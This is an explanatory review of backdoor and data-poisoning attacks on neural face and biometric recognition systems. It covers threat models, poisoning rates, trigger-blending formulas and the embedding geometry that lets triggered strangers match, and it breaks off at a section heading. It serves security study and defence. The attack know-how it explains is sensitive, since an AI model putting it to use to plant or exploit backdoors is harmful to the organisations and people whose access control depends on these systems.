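# Backdoor and data-poisoning attacks on biometric recognition systems, and the defences tested against them

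## How does biometric recognition work, and what does poisoning it mean?

Biometric recognition systems identify people by physical or behavioural traits such as the face, the voice, the iris or a fingerprint. They are used to unlock phones, check travellers at borders and, at some companies, replace staff badges. These systems increasingly rely on neural networks, which learn to tell people apart from large collections of photographs or recordings. The organisation that runs a system often gets its data, or the finished network, from somebody else, which gives an attacker the chance to tamper with either. Tampering can plant a *backdoor* (or trojan), a hidden behaviour in the model that does not show on ordinary inputs but is activated by a particular pattern, object or sound, called the *trigger*.

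*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a company that uses face recognition to admit staff. An insider slips a few dozen doctored photos into the training data, and the system then identifies anyone wearing a particular pair of reading glasses as a senior employee with access to most of the rooms. It still recognises everybody else correctly, so a routine accuracy test doesn't reveal the attack.

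### From the camera to a decision

Suppose Anna joins that company. On her first day she *enrols*. A camera takes her picture, a neural network turns the picture into an *embedding* (a list of numbers that lets software compare two faces), and the system stores the embedding as her *template*. The next morning, the system makes a new embedding. If she first taps a card or types her name, the system compares the new embedding only with her template. This is called *verification*, written 1:1. If she just looks at the camera, the system searches the templates of all staff. This is called *identification*, written 1:n.

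Several things happen between the picture and the decision. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a study of backdoors in complete face recognition systems, worked with these stages:

1. Detection. A neural network finds the face in the picture and returns a box around it, plus the positions of landmarks such as the eyes.
2. Alignment. Ordinary geometry, with no network involved, rotates and scales the face until the eyes sit at fixed positions (30% and 70% of the way across, a third of the way down).
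3. Liveness check, also known as antispoofing or presentation attack detection. Another network tries to reject photographs, replays and masks.
4. Embedding. A further network turns the aligned face, now 112 by 112 pixels, into 512 numbers.
5. Comparison. A matcher measures how close the new embedding is to the stored one and accepts the person if they are close enough.

*Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) points out that designers make face recognition tolerant of changes in pose, expression and lighting, and that this tolerance may also lead a system to accept a photo of Anna in place of Anna. The liveness check is meant to prevent this. Detection, liveness and embedding each depend on a trained network, so any of them could contain a backdoor.

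The embedding stage also makes a system *open-set*, meaning that it can handle people who were not in its training data by comparing their embeddings. A *closed-set classifier* can only assign a face to an identity in its training data, so it has to be retrained when a company hires another employee. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *DiffMI*, a paper about reconstructing faces from stolen embeddings, that developers typically train the embedding network on public datasets and that new users can enrol without retraining.

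Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) observe in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* that earlier backdoor research concentrated on closed-set classifiers, while practical applications commonly use open-set recognition. In a closed-set classifier, Anna is one of the training labels, so an attacker can attach her label to pictures of other people. In an open-set system, Anna is probably not in the training data, so the attacker has to teach the network something about the trigger itself.

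### Thresholds, errors and a shared trigger

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings $a$ and $b$ it is

$$S(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

where $a \cdot b$ is the sum of the products of matching entries and $\|a\|$ is the length of $a$. The result lies between −1 and 1, and the system accepts the pair if $S$ reaches a threshold $\tau$.

The system will make two kinds of error at any threshold. The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between samples from different people that the system wrongly accepts. The *false non-match rate* is the share of comparisons between samples from the same person that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures both rates for software that companies submit, using millions of comparisons.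 For unlocking a phone, NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors* suggests that one false match in 10,000 attempts and one false non-match in 100,000 might be a good balance.

The same threshold can produce far too many false matches when used for identification. If comparisons were independent, a search through 10,000 templates at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce at least one wrong match about 63% of the time. NIST warns that real search systems are more complicated than a series of separate comparisons. Evaluators therefore report separate false positive and false negative identification rates for searches.

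Researchers don't always choose thresholds the way operators do. Wang and colleagues set theirs to minimise the equal error rate, the level at which false matches and false non-matches are equally common. NIST has deprecated that measure in its current iris evaluation because it typically corresponds to thresholds far from those used in practice. A loose threshold makes all false matches more likely, including those caused by a trigger, so an attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold.

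In this invented example of a trigger, embeddings have four entries instead of 512, and the threshold is 0.5. That threshold is plausible because *NTD* (2021), a paper on backdoor detection, set separate cosine thresholds for individual people, with examples between about 0.46 and 0.53, and the resulting false acceptance rates were 0.1% or less. Ben is a stranger to Anna. The fourth entry stays at zero in a clean network whatever people wear, but a sticker on the cheek raises it to 5 in the backdoored network.

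| Comparison | Embeddings | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna enrolled, Anna next morning | (4, 3, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 3, 0) | 16/25 = 0.64 | match |
| Anna, Ben, no sticker | (4, 3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 4, 0) | 9/25 = 0.36 | no match |
| Anna, Ben, both with sticker | (4, 3, 0, 5) and (0, 3, 4, 5) | 34/50 = 0.68 | match |
| Anna without sticker, Ben with it | (4, 3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 4, 5) | 9/35.4 = 0.25 | no match |

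With the sticker on, the two strangers resemble each other more than Anna resembles herself on a different day. The push could be smaller, since any value above about 2.65 in the fourth entry would put them above the threshold. As the last row shows, if only Ben wears the sticker, he is further from Anna than before, so this attack needs an accomplice who enrolled with the trigger on. A real network wouldn't confine the effect to one entry, but the geometry is similar. Le Roux and colleagues describe the backdoor as reserving a region of the embedding space for triggered faces.

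### Poisoned data and how to count it

*Data poisoning* means adding or altering training or enrolment data so that the system misbehaves as the attacker wants. Planting a backdoor is one use of it. Chen and colleagues remark that most earlier poisoning research aimed to make a model worse overall, which is much easier to notice. An attacker can also poison a system without touching its training data. In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) attacked the stored template, exploiting systems that update it automatically as users age or change their appearance.

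Attackers who poison training data can use false labels or correct ones. In *dirty-label poisoning*, the doctored samples carry false identity labels, such as a photo of Ben wearing the trigger glasses filed under Anna's name. In *clean-label poisoning*, every label is correct, so the photo would show Anna herself in the glasses. Someone checking names against faces would catch the photo of Ben but find nothing wrong with the photo of Anna. In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) link the distinction to the attacker's access, since the legitimate trainer labels the data in a clean-label attack.

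The *poisoning rate* is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered, or $m/(n+m)$ for $m$ poisoned and $n$ clean samples. Comparing rates across studies can mislead badly because training sets differ so much in size. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020) reports attacks that needed a rate of 15–25%, whereas Chen and colleagues needed about 50 samples in a training set of some 600,000, or less than 0.01%. But Wenger and colleagues trained on only about 430 clean photos, so a rate of 25% comes to roughly 140 poisoned ones. The numbers of poisoned samples are therefore comparable, although the rates differ more than a thousandfold.

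Guo and colleagues also define a per-class rate, the poisoned share of one person's photos, and papers do not always make clear which rate they mean. Le Roux and colleagues list rates of 0.05 for dirty-label attacks and 0.3 for clean-label attacks on the embedding network. Their clean-label attack alters only the photos of one identity among thousands, so the 0.3 is presumably a share of that person's photos rather than of the whole dataset.

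The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs on which the system does what the attacker intended. For a closed-set classifier, that means assigning the input to the target identity. For an open-set recogniser, Le Roux and colleagues use the false match rate between triggered photos of different people, as in the third row of the table above. In the study by Wenger and colleagues, even a network with no backdoor scores about 10%, probably because they had ten volunteers and a tenth of the test photos showed the target. Guo and colleagues leave the target's own photos out of the test.

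To make poisoned samples in bulk, researchers usually draw the trigger into existing images with software. Le Roux and colleagues write the operation as

$$x_{po} = (1-M)\otimes x_{cl} \;+\; \alpha\, M \otimes T \;+\; (1-\alpha)\, M \otimes x_{cl}$$

Here $x_{cl}$ is the clean image, as an array of pixel values, $x_{po}$ is the poisoned image, and $T$ is the trigger image. The mask $M$ is a grid of zeros and ones the size of the image, with ones where the trigger goes. The sign $\otimes$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The transparency factor $\alpha$ ranges from 0, where the trigger is invisible, to 1, where it is opaque, which is the reverse of what its name suggests.

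Outside the mask, only the first term remains, so the image is unchanged. Inside the mask, each pixel is a mixture of the clean pixel and the trigger pixel. If the clean pixel has brightness 200, the trigger pixel 50, and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the result is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 200 = 155. A mask that covers a small area gives a *patch* trigger, such as a coloured square in the corner of the face. A mask that covers the whole face gives a *diffuse* trigger, such as a faint wave pattern.

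The attacker can also use one value of $\alpha$ to poison the training data and another to activate the backdoor. Chen and colleagues blended glasses into the training photos at $\alpha = 0.2$, where people can hardly see them, and used fully opaque glasses to activate the backdoor.

### Other attacks that end in a false match

Backdoors share their outcome with several other attacks. The differences lie in what the attacker alters, and when.

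| Attack | What the attacker alters | When |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | The training data or the network, and later the input, by adding the trigger | Before deployment, then again at the sensor |
| Presentation attack | What the sensor sees: a printed photo, a replayed video, a mask, a fingerprint mould | At the sensor |
| Adversarial example | The input, with changes computed to exploit an untampered network | After training |
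| Face morph | The photo that goes into a passport or an enrolment record | Before or during enrolment |

NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. Earlier researchers had fooled face recognition with adversarial glasses, but they had to craft a pair for each wearer. Because a backdoor attacker also controls training data, the glasses in Chen and colleagues' attack can be an ordinary commercial pair, and anyone who knows which pair it is can wear them.

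A face morph blends photographs of different people into one image that matches each of them. In its guidance on detecting morphs, NIST (2025) gives the example of two people who can use the same passport, and attributes the risk to procedures that let applicants submit their own photos. The morph causes false matches by corrupting the photo on record, without changing the recognition network.

Attackers can combine these methods, and some cases are hard to classify. An attacker might, for instance, put a backdoor in the liveness check to let a presentation attack through. Le Roux and colleagues also tested a computer-optimised mask that makes a clean network match two people who both wear it. To an observer at the door, this looks the same as the sticker example, but nobody has tampered with the network's training, so the mask counts as an adversarial example, and inspecting the network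 for a backdoor would find nothing.

### Three levels of evidence

The blending formula describes a digital edit to an image file. Real glasses tilt, reflect light and cast shadows, and different cameras record them differently. How well a reported success rate predicts success at a real door therefore depends on whether the trigger was edited into the image or photographed.

The weakest evidence comes from *digital triggers*, which software draws into an image or sound file. These include software copies of real objects. For their main experiments, Chen and colleagues laid pictures of glasses from the internet over faces from YouTube videos, though they also ran some physical tests. Recent work often tests only digital triggers. *FIDA* (2026) reports high success rates for a new attack on face-representation networks. Its triggers correspond to natural facial features, and it leaves versions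 made with makeup or accessories to future work.

A *photographed trigger* is a real object on or near a real person, captured in a photo that is given to a model. Wenger and colleagues took 3,205 photos of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven objects that included sunglasses, a bandana and stickers. The photos have real lighting and angles, but they went as files directly to a closed-set classifier, so the experiment leaves out the liveness check and the comparison with an enrolled template.

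In a *live-capture test*, real people present the trigger to the camera or microphone of a complete recognition system. Such tests are scarce and small. In one, Le Roux and colleagues backdoored an embedding network using a beige sticky note as the trigger. The attack success rate was 100% on edited files. Ten people then held up the real note to a system with detection, liveness check and matching in place, and about 70% of the attempts succeeded when both pictures came from the same day. The rate fell to around 20% when the pictures came from different days, which Le Roux and colleagues attribute to changes in conditions such as lighting. These percentages are rough, because the test had only ten people and some fifty pairs of faces per day. But an attacker who relies on an accomplice's enrolment will normally turn up on a later day, so 20% is the more relevant figure for this note.

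## What is the attacker assumed to be able to do?

The sticky-note attack requires two people with different kinds of access. One gets doctored photos into the training data, and the other, already a legitimate user, enrols while holding the note. Other studies assume much less or much more. Security researchers call these assumptions a *threat model*, and a high success rate should worry an operator only if somebody could plausibly meet them. Threat models for biometric backdoors differ mainly in what the attacker can tamper with, what they know, what they must do at the sensor, and whether an insider has to enrol with the trigger.

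### What the attacker touches

In their overview, Guo and colleagues distinguish partial from full control of training. An attacker with partial control can put samples into the training data, but someone honest runs the training. *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition* (2022) assumes such an attacker, who needs access to the training data but not to the rest of the training environment. Because the honest trainer might inspect the data, this attacker has a reason to keep the labels correct. *From Detection to Correction* (2025), which proposes a defence, assumes an attacker who can write to an authentication system's training data, leaves every label correct and uses triggers that look natural, such as makeup.

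An attacker with full control trains the network. Guo and colleagues describe a user who lacks the resources to train a network and pays a third party to do it. The third party chooses the data and labels, and can rewrite the *loss function*, the formula that scores the network's errors during training. Nobody else sees the poisoned samples, so they can be as crude as the attacker likes. The user can try the finished network on test photos and perhaps inspect its *weights*, the numbers it has learned, but cannot see how it was trained.

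Some attackers edit the network's weights after training. Guo and colleagues set this case aside as less common. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats it as one of the main routes, and includes tampered model files and even single bits flipped in a device's memory. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) applies weight edits to face recognition, so that the network makes mistakes only on specific people. *FaceHack* (2020) lists seven methods that earlier work used to plant a backdoor, including one that passes the backdoor from a pretrained "teacher" network to a "student" network built on it.

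An attacker can also poison a system through enrolment. In *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (2020), the attacker registers poisoned faces like any other user, and the operator later trains the network on them during an update. That assumption is reasonable for a closed-set classifier, but in an open-set system the attack would work only if the operator also kept enrolment photos for retraining. The template attack by Lovisotto and colleagues doesn't require this, because it changes the stored template rather than the network.

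### What the attacker knows, and what happens at the sensor

An attack is usually called *white-box* if the attacker knows the network's internals and *black-box* if not, but papers use the terms differently. Le Roux and colleagues call an attack black-box if it only poisons data, and white-box if the attacker also controls training. In *Light Can Hack Your Face!*, a black-box attacker can submit faces to the system and see its decisions. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) presents FIBA, the optimised mask that Le Roux and colleagues tested on clean networks. The paper's black-box attacker has no information about the target system, and designs the mask on a substitute network, hoping it will also work on the target. A black-box attacker may therefore be able to add to the training set in one paper and have no access to it in another.

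Poisoning requires little knowledge of the network, because the attacker creates a new weakness instead of finding an existing one. In Chen and colleagues' study, the attacker knows nothing about the network. Threat models also limit what the defender knows, which matters when comparing defences. *From Detection to Correction*, for instance, assumes that the defender has no verified clean data and doesn't know what the trigger looks like.

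To trigger a backdoor at the sensor, the attacker may have to wear glasses or a mask, hold up an object or stand in controlled light. In *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021), the attacker only shows his own face. The paper points out that a camera takes a new picture at every attempt, so the backdoor has to respond to any photo of him. If he could feed an image file directly into the network, the backdoor would only have to respond to one particular file. Such a backdoor is easier to build, but using it requires breaking into the system behind the camera, and an attacker who has done that may have simpler options.

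### Whom the attacker can impersonate

In a *One-to-One* attack, one person passes as one chosen victim. Suppose Ben wants Anna's access rights and has a friend at the firm that trains the network. The friend trains it to give Ben's face an embedding close to Anna's. Anna doesn't cooperate and needn't know. But Ben has to choose her before training starts, and if she leaves the company, he needs a new victim and a retrained network. Le Roux and colleagues call this attack closed-set and identity-specific, and cite *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection on Open-Set Classification* (2024) as an example. Chen and colleagues' attack also targets one victim, but anyone who wears the glasses can pass as that person.

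In an *All-to-One* attack, anyone with the trigger matches anyone who enrolled with it. Suppose Carl, who works in Anna's building, enrols wearing patterned glasses. When Ben puts on an identical pair, the system matches him to Carl. (In general backdoor research, "all-to-one" usually means that every triggered input gets one fixed label, which is closer to what Chen and colleagues did.) The attacker doesn't have to name a victim before training, and one poisoned network could work at every site that installs it, but someone must enrol with the trigger at each site.

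Ben also gets only Carl's access rights, while a One-to-One attacker can choose to impersonate somebody senior. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* describes two kinds of insider, one whom the attackers have compromised and one who sells his access for profit. Both take a considerable risk, because the door log will list every intruder under the insider's name.

A *Master Face* attack needs no insider. Suppose Dan works for the service that trains the network, and has trained it to match his face to any template. He can walk up to any door that uses the network, type in an employee's number and get in, even if that employee enrolled years after the training. The Master Key paper by Guo and colleagues describes this attack and assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the system and full control of training. Le Roux and colleagues use the name Master Face for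 a trigger that makes its wearer match many people who enrolled without it, and also tried to produce this effect with poisoned data alone.

They had little success with it on embedding networks, and geometry suggests a reason. Suppose that the embeddings of all enrolled people are at right angles to each other, so that any two have a cosine similarity of 0. For any other embedding, the squares of its similarities to these people add up to at most 1. If it is to match $n$ of them at threshold $\tau$, then

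$$n\tau^2 \le 1, \quad\text{so}\quad n \le \frac{1}{\tau^2}$$

If embeddings were exactly perpendicular, one face could match at most four people at a threshold of 0.5, however large the company. Real embeddings aren't exactly perpendicular, so the true limit is higher, but a face is unlikely to resemble everybody if the network separates people well.

The network in the Master Key paper isn't subject to this limit because it passes the differences between the two faces' features through further trained layers instead of comparing cosine similarity with a threshold. Those layers output the probability that the faces belong to the same person, and they can learn to output a high probability whenever one of the faces is Dan's.

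The table gives each study's main assumptions.

| Study | Touches | Knows about the network | At the sensor | Insider enrols with trigger? | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Training photos and labels | Nothing | Wears glasses | No | Any wearer passes as one victim |
| Wenger and colleagues | Training photos and labels | Little needed | Wears an everyday object | No | Any wearer passes as one victim |
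| *From Detection to Correction* | Training data, labels kept correct | Something ("grey-box") | Shows a natural-looking trigger | No | Passes as a privileged user |
| *Light Can Hack Your Face!* | Registered faces | Its decisions | Stands in controlled light | Attacker registers poisoned faces | Passes as one victim |
| Guo and colleagues (Master Key) | Data, labels and training | Everything | Shows his own face | No | Master Face |
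| Voth and colleagues | Data and loss function | Everything | Shows the trigger | Yes | All-to-One |
| Le Roux and colleagues | Data of one network in the system | Little needed | Wears or holds the trigger | Yes | Mainly All-to-One |
| *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* | The enrolled record | Everything, or nothing | Wears the mask | Yes | Like All-to-One, with a clean network |
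| *Facial Misrecognition Systems* | Finished weights | The weights | Shows a chosen person's face | No | Errors on chosen people |

### Where each attack would fit

Building access suits the All-to-One attack best. Staff may enrol at an unattended kiosk or through an app, and nobody watches the door in the morning. If the company trains a classifier on photos of its own staff, the attack by Chen and colleagues also fits, and it needs no accomplice at enrolment.

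On a phone, an All-to-One attack makes little sense, since the owner would have to enrol with the trigger to let strangers in. A One-to-One attacker would have to know who the victim is when the manufacturer trains the network. A Master Face would be far more valuable because it could open any phone that uses that network, but the attacker would need access to the manufacturer's training process.

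At a staffed border gate, the reference picture is the passport photo. An All-to-One attacker would need the trigger both in that photo and on the traveller's face, in front of an officer. Automatic checks might not catch the trigger. Le Roux and colleagues ran face images containing their triggers through a photo-quality model, and in this preliminary test most seemed to meet passport standards. A person would probably notice a patch of coloured noise, but perhaps not an ordinary pair of glasses. A Master Face attacker could use a stolen passport without a trigger, though the officer might see that the photo shows someone else.

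With a watchlist, the authorities choose the pictures, and a wanted person wants to avoid a match. All three goals produce matches, so they don't help that person, though a Master Face could overwhelm the operators with false alarms. Le Roux and colleagues do not study evasion. The altered weights in *Facial Misrecognition Systems* seem closer to what a wanted person would need.

### How plausible are these attackers?

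One reason to take these attacks seriously is the way organisations obtain networks. Unnervik (2024), in *Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms*, observes that better recognition takes more data, computing power and expertise, which pushes organisations towards outside suppliers. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, also note that developers can get faces from the internet much more easily than irises or fingerprints, which require special sensors. If an outside firm then labels the pictures, its staff could add false labels without supplying any photos.

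An attacker who posts a photo online can't control whether collectors add it to a training set under the chosen name. A collector who discards photos that look unlike the others under the same name will remove many false labels, and one who limits the number of photos per person makes it harder to insert enough poisoned samples. Le Roux and colleagues recommend such a limit and large datasets that contain many identities. Poisoning scraped data therefore looks fairly unreliable for an outsider. An employee of the collector or the labelling firm has a much better chance of succeeding.

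The threat from pretrained networks is harder to dismiss, because a malicious supplier designed the network and so has white-box access to it. Kilany and Mahfouz doubt that attackers often have such access in practice, since designers rarely publish their parameters. That is a fair objection to many adversarial-example attacks, but it doesn't apply to a malicious supplier.

Supervised enrolment would stop many All-to-One attacks if the supervisor knows what to look for. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* reports that users are rarely supervised when they enrol or authenticate, based on a questionnaire about the kind of enrolment people often use. If respondents mostly had phones and apps in mind, we can learn little from their answers about a security desk where a guard takes the picture.

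The hardest objection to answer seems to be that most of these attackers have easier options. Carl could lend Ben his card or hold a side door open. Someone who wants to share a passport can try a face morph. Even if Carl enrols in disguise, he may not need a backdoor. Le Roux and colleagues found that FIBA's mask did about as well against a clean network as patch triggers did against a poisoned one. The mask is larger and more conspicuous than the patches, so the main benefit of poisoning is a more discreet trigger. A supplier who can rig the network may also be able to rig the software that opens the door.

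A backdoor could be worth the trouble in some cases because it can work at every site that uses the network, and it sits among millions of weights that nobody can read like program code. These advantages suit a patient attacker, such as an intelligence service with access to a supplier, more than a burglar who wants to get into one building.

Researchers carried out all the attacks in the table. Le Roux and colleagues base their argument on how organisations obtain data and networks, and cite no case of a criminal backdooring a biometric system in use. The absence of a cited case is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a successful intrusion would appear in the log as a normal admission, and an operator who noticed the wrong match would probably blame ordinary error.

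### What the surveys find missing

*A Comprehensive Survey on Backdoor Attacks and Their Defenses in Face Recognition* (*IEEE Access*, 2024), by Quentin Le Roux and a partly different group of co-authors, reconsiders the threat to face recognition now that organisations commonly pay others to train and host their networks. It reviews the attacks and defences that researchers had demonstrated on such systems. Le Roux and colleagues later cite it for the criticisms that most studies treat face recognition as closed-set classification and that most examine one component in isolation, usually the matching stage.

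The closed-set assumption matters because it means the system already has a label for the victim that the attacker can use, which an open-set system usually lacks. Voth and colleagues tested the older attacks in open-set recognition and found that they performed poorly. The networks the researchers backdoored by training a classifier also recognised ordinary faces so badly that an operator would be unlikely to use them. High success rates on closed-set classifiers therefore don't by themselves show a risk to open-set products, although they remain relevant where a company trains a classifier on its own staff.

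Other surveys cover related topics. Kilany and Mahfouz concentrate on adversarial examples and define poisoning only briefly. *Exploring the Security of Mobile Face Recognition* classifies attacks on smartphones and includes work up to 2025. *Backdoor Attacks against Voice Recognition Systems* (2024) aims to provide the thorough review that its authors thought was missing for sound, and covers both speech and speaker recognition. Abbasi and colleagues survey computer vision in general and see gaps in research on supply chains and hardware, and in defences that come with a guarantee.

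Le Roux and colleagues addressed the isolation problem by testing complete systems, but they list several limitations. Their liveness checks were simple live-or-fake classifiers, because companies keep the best methods and datasets private. They backdoored only one network at a time, because that already gave them more than 400 configurations to cover. They studied only networks that run one after another, although some real systems run networks in parallel or share features between them. They also call for more tests with real people and for ways to find the poisoned embedding that an All-to-One attack has to leave among the enrolled records.

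## How does poisoned training data plant a trigger in a face recogniser?

Researchers planted the first backdoors in closed-set classifiers. Two research groups have reached different conclusions about whether poisoned photos alone are enough to plant one in an open-set recogniser.

### Two rules in one training run

A classifier learns by adjusting its weights, $\theta$, to reduce its loss, $L$. In their overview, Guo and colleagues write training on poisoned data as

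$$\theta_{\text{backdoored}} = \arg\min_\theta \left( \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_j), \tilde{y}_j\big) \right)$$

The left-hand sum covers the $n$ clean photos $x_i$ with their labels $y_i$, and the right-hand sum covers the $m$ poisoned photos $\tilde{x}_j$ with their labels $\tilde{y}_j$. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the total. An honest trainer never sees the two sums separately, because the software processes all the photos in the same way, as a single dataset.

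Lowering one of the two sums hardly raises the other. If no clean photo contains the trigger glasses, the network can learn that the glasses mean Anna without getting any clean photo wrong. That one rule fits every poisoned photo, so the network doesn't have to memorise them one by one. This is probably why a few poisoned photos can be enough. *FaceHack* warns, however, that a very high poisoning rate makes the network worse at recognising ordinary faces, while a very low one produces a weak backdoor.

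Chen and colleagues describe an attack by its *key* and the inputs that the key should make the network misclassify. An *input-instance key* is a single picture, such as a photo of Ben, and the backdoor should respond to anything very similar to it. Five poisoned samples among some 600,000 were enough to plant this kind of backdoor. With a *pattern key*, such as the glasses, the backdoor should respond to the pattern on any face. This took the roughly 50 samples mentioned earlier and gave a success rate above 90%. The pattern key probably needs more examples because the network has to learn that the wearer doesn't matter.

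Both strategies worked on two open-source face recognition models. Chen and colleagues contrast their numbers with earlier poisoning research, which often assumed that the attacker could supply about 20% of the training set. One dishonest person in a data collection team could plausibly add 50 photos, but adding 120,000 would be much harder.

### Triggers that look like part of the face

*FaceHack* used changes to the face itself as triggers, because a border officer can ask a traveller to take off a trigger such as glasses. Some changes were made with FaceApp, a photo-editing app whose filters make people look older or younger, or add makeup or a smile. Others were natural expressions, including a smile, arched eyebrows, narrowed eyes and a slightly open mouth.

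The paper describes two settings for these triggers. On a dating website that identifies users by their profile pictures, an attacker could upload a filtered photo. At an automated border gate, the attacker would make the chosen expression in front of the camera. In both cases, an outside firm trains the classifier and gives the poisoned photos false labels.

These triggers are deliberately large. Some defences of the time searched for a small, fixed patch that changes the network's answer. According to *FaceHack*, the largest trigger that Neural Cleanse, one such defence, had detected covered 39% of the image in a simple greyscale dataset. A filter or a smile alters much of the face and looks different on each person, so a search for one small patch may miss it.

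But other people smile too, which is a drawback in a trigger. In the border scenario, the clean training photos show expressionless faces, and all the smiling faces are labelled with the target's name. The backdoor stays hidden only while the system is tested on expressionless faces. If an operator tested it on a few smiling colleagues, it would identify all of them as the target.

Researchers also dispute how well the method works. *FaceHack* reports that the attack succeeded without hurting ordinary performance, but Sun, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *MakeupAttack*, say that it is not significantly effective. They say inconspicuous triggers are generally difficult to use on faces. The trigger has to be faint because people notice even slight changes to a face, but a network can fail to detect a faint trigger because photos of the same person already differ in lighting, pose and sharpness.

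One attack trains the trigger and the classifier together. A second network, the generator, copies makeup from a reference photo onto photos of other people's faces. The classifier trains on these altered photos, which are labelled with the target's name. The attacker then adjusts the generator so that the classifier's internal features for the altered photos come closer to its features for the target's real photos, produces a new batch of poisoned photos, and repeats the cycle. Different faces receive makeup from different reference photos, which spreads the poisoned samples out, so a defender who looks for a tight cluster of suspicious photos is less likely to find one.

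Sun and colleagues call this a black-box attack because the attacker only queries the network and poisons its data, but the procedure seems to require more access. The attacker fetches the best saved version of the network, works with its internal features, and replaces the poisoned photos during training. An insider who slipped some photos into a collection months earlier could do none of this. The makeup trigger is also digital, and someone applying real makeup might not reproduce it closely enough.

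Sun and colleagues also mention BHF2, an earlier attack that hides marks in the eyebrows or beard. All these methods make the trigger harder to see, but they still rely on false labels.

### When every label is correct

Clean-label poisoning uses correctly labelled photos, which makes the trigger much harder to plant. If a photo of Ben in the glasses is labelled as Anna, only the glasses link the photo to her name. But if the photo shows Anna in the glasses, the network can match her name to her face, so it is less likely to learn to rely on the glasses.

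*Wicked Oddities* (2024) notes that clean-label attacks have tended to need a high poisoning rate, be less effective, or both. It also cites earlier research which found that triggers designed for false labels work poorly with correct ones. An attacker can improve a clean-label attack by choosing photos that are hard for a network to learn, such as those with a high loss or those it classifies correctly at one point in training and wrongly later. The glasses are more useful to the network in a photo where Anna is hard to recognise.

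Choosing well normally requires some knowledge of the training data. *Wicked Oddities* studies an attacker who supplies only photos of the target and knows nothing about the network or the other people in the dataset, with face recognition as one example. This is realistic when, for instance, a company asks its staff for pictures. Anna can send in twenty correctly labelled photos of herself, wearing the glasses in the blurry ones. If the company trains a classifier on its staff, Ben could then put on the same glasses and pass as Anna.

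### What changes when the output is an embedding

An embedding network also starts out as a classifier, with an extra layer during training that holds one list of numbers, or *class vector*, for each person in the training data. Le Roux and colleagues explain that the usual methods scale all embeddings and class vectors to length 1, so that only the angles between them matter. The network is trained to bring each photo's embedding close to that person's class vector and keep it away from the others.

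Being slightly closer to the right vector is enough for classification, but it leaves little room for people the network has never seen. *Margin losses* therefore make the task artificially harder. In ArcFace, a widely used example, the loss for one photo of person $y$ is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\varphi_y + m)}}{e^{s\cos(\varphi_y + m)} + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{s\cos\varphi_j}}$$

Here $\varphi_j$ is the angle between the photo's embedding and the class vector of person $j$, $s$ is a scaling factor and $m$ is the margin. CosFace, another popular version, replaces $\cos(\varphi_y + m)$ with $\cos\varphi_y - m$. SphereFace multiplies the angle by $m$.

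Suppose a photo lies 40° from the right class vector and 60° from the nearest wrong one. An ordinary classifier would already label it correctly. With a margin of 0.5 radians, about 29°, the loss treats the 40° as 69°, which is worse than 60°, so training keeps moving the photo towards the right vector. The photo has to be within about 31° of that vector before the right class scores highest. As a result, photos of the same person end up close together, with gaps between people.

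When training ends, the developers discard the class vectors, along with their labels, and keep only the part of the network that produces embeddings. A fixed target class is then no longer useful to an attacker. The attacker can label triggered photos as somebody in the training data, but that person is probably a celebrity from a public dataset who isn't enrolled in the deployed system.

During training, the label pulled all the triggered photos towards one class vector, so the finished network may still map triggered faces to that part of the embedding space, including the faces of people it has never seen. Le Roux and colleagues call this reserving a region.

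A little geometry shows how strong the pull has to be. Call the centre of the reserved region the trigger direction, and suppose it is at right angles to ordinary faces. Two strangers have an ordinary cosine similarity of $S_0$. If the trigger moves both of their embeddings to an angle $\theta$ from the trigger direction, their similarity becomes

$$S_{\text{both}} = \cos^2\theta + S_0\sin^2\theta$$

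The first term comes from the trigger they share, and the second is what remains of the resemblance between their faces. If only one of them has the trigger, the similarity is

$$S_{\text{one}} = S_0\sin\theta$$

In the sticker example with Anna and Ben, $S_0$ was 0.36 and the sticker put both at 45° from the trigger direction. The formulas give 0.5 + 0.18 = 0.68 with two stickers and 0.25 with one, matching that example's table. For strangers whose faces have nothing in common, $S_0$ is 0, and a threshold of 0.5 requires an angle of 45° or less. Margin training pulls photos much closer than 45° to their class vector, so if the trigger works on new faces at all, the angle is somewhat smaller than the attacker needs. By the second formula, a stronger trigger pull makes a triggered face less similar to anyone who enrolled without the trigger.

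### Does the attacker have to change the loss?

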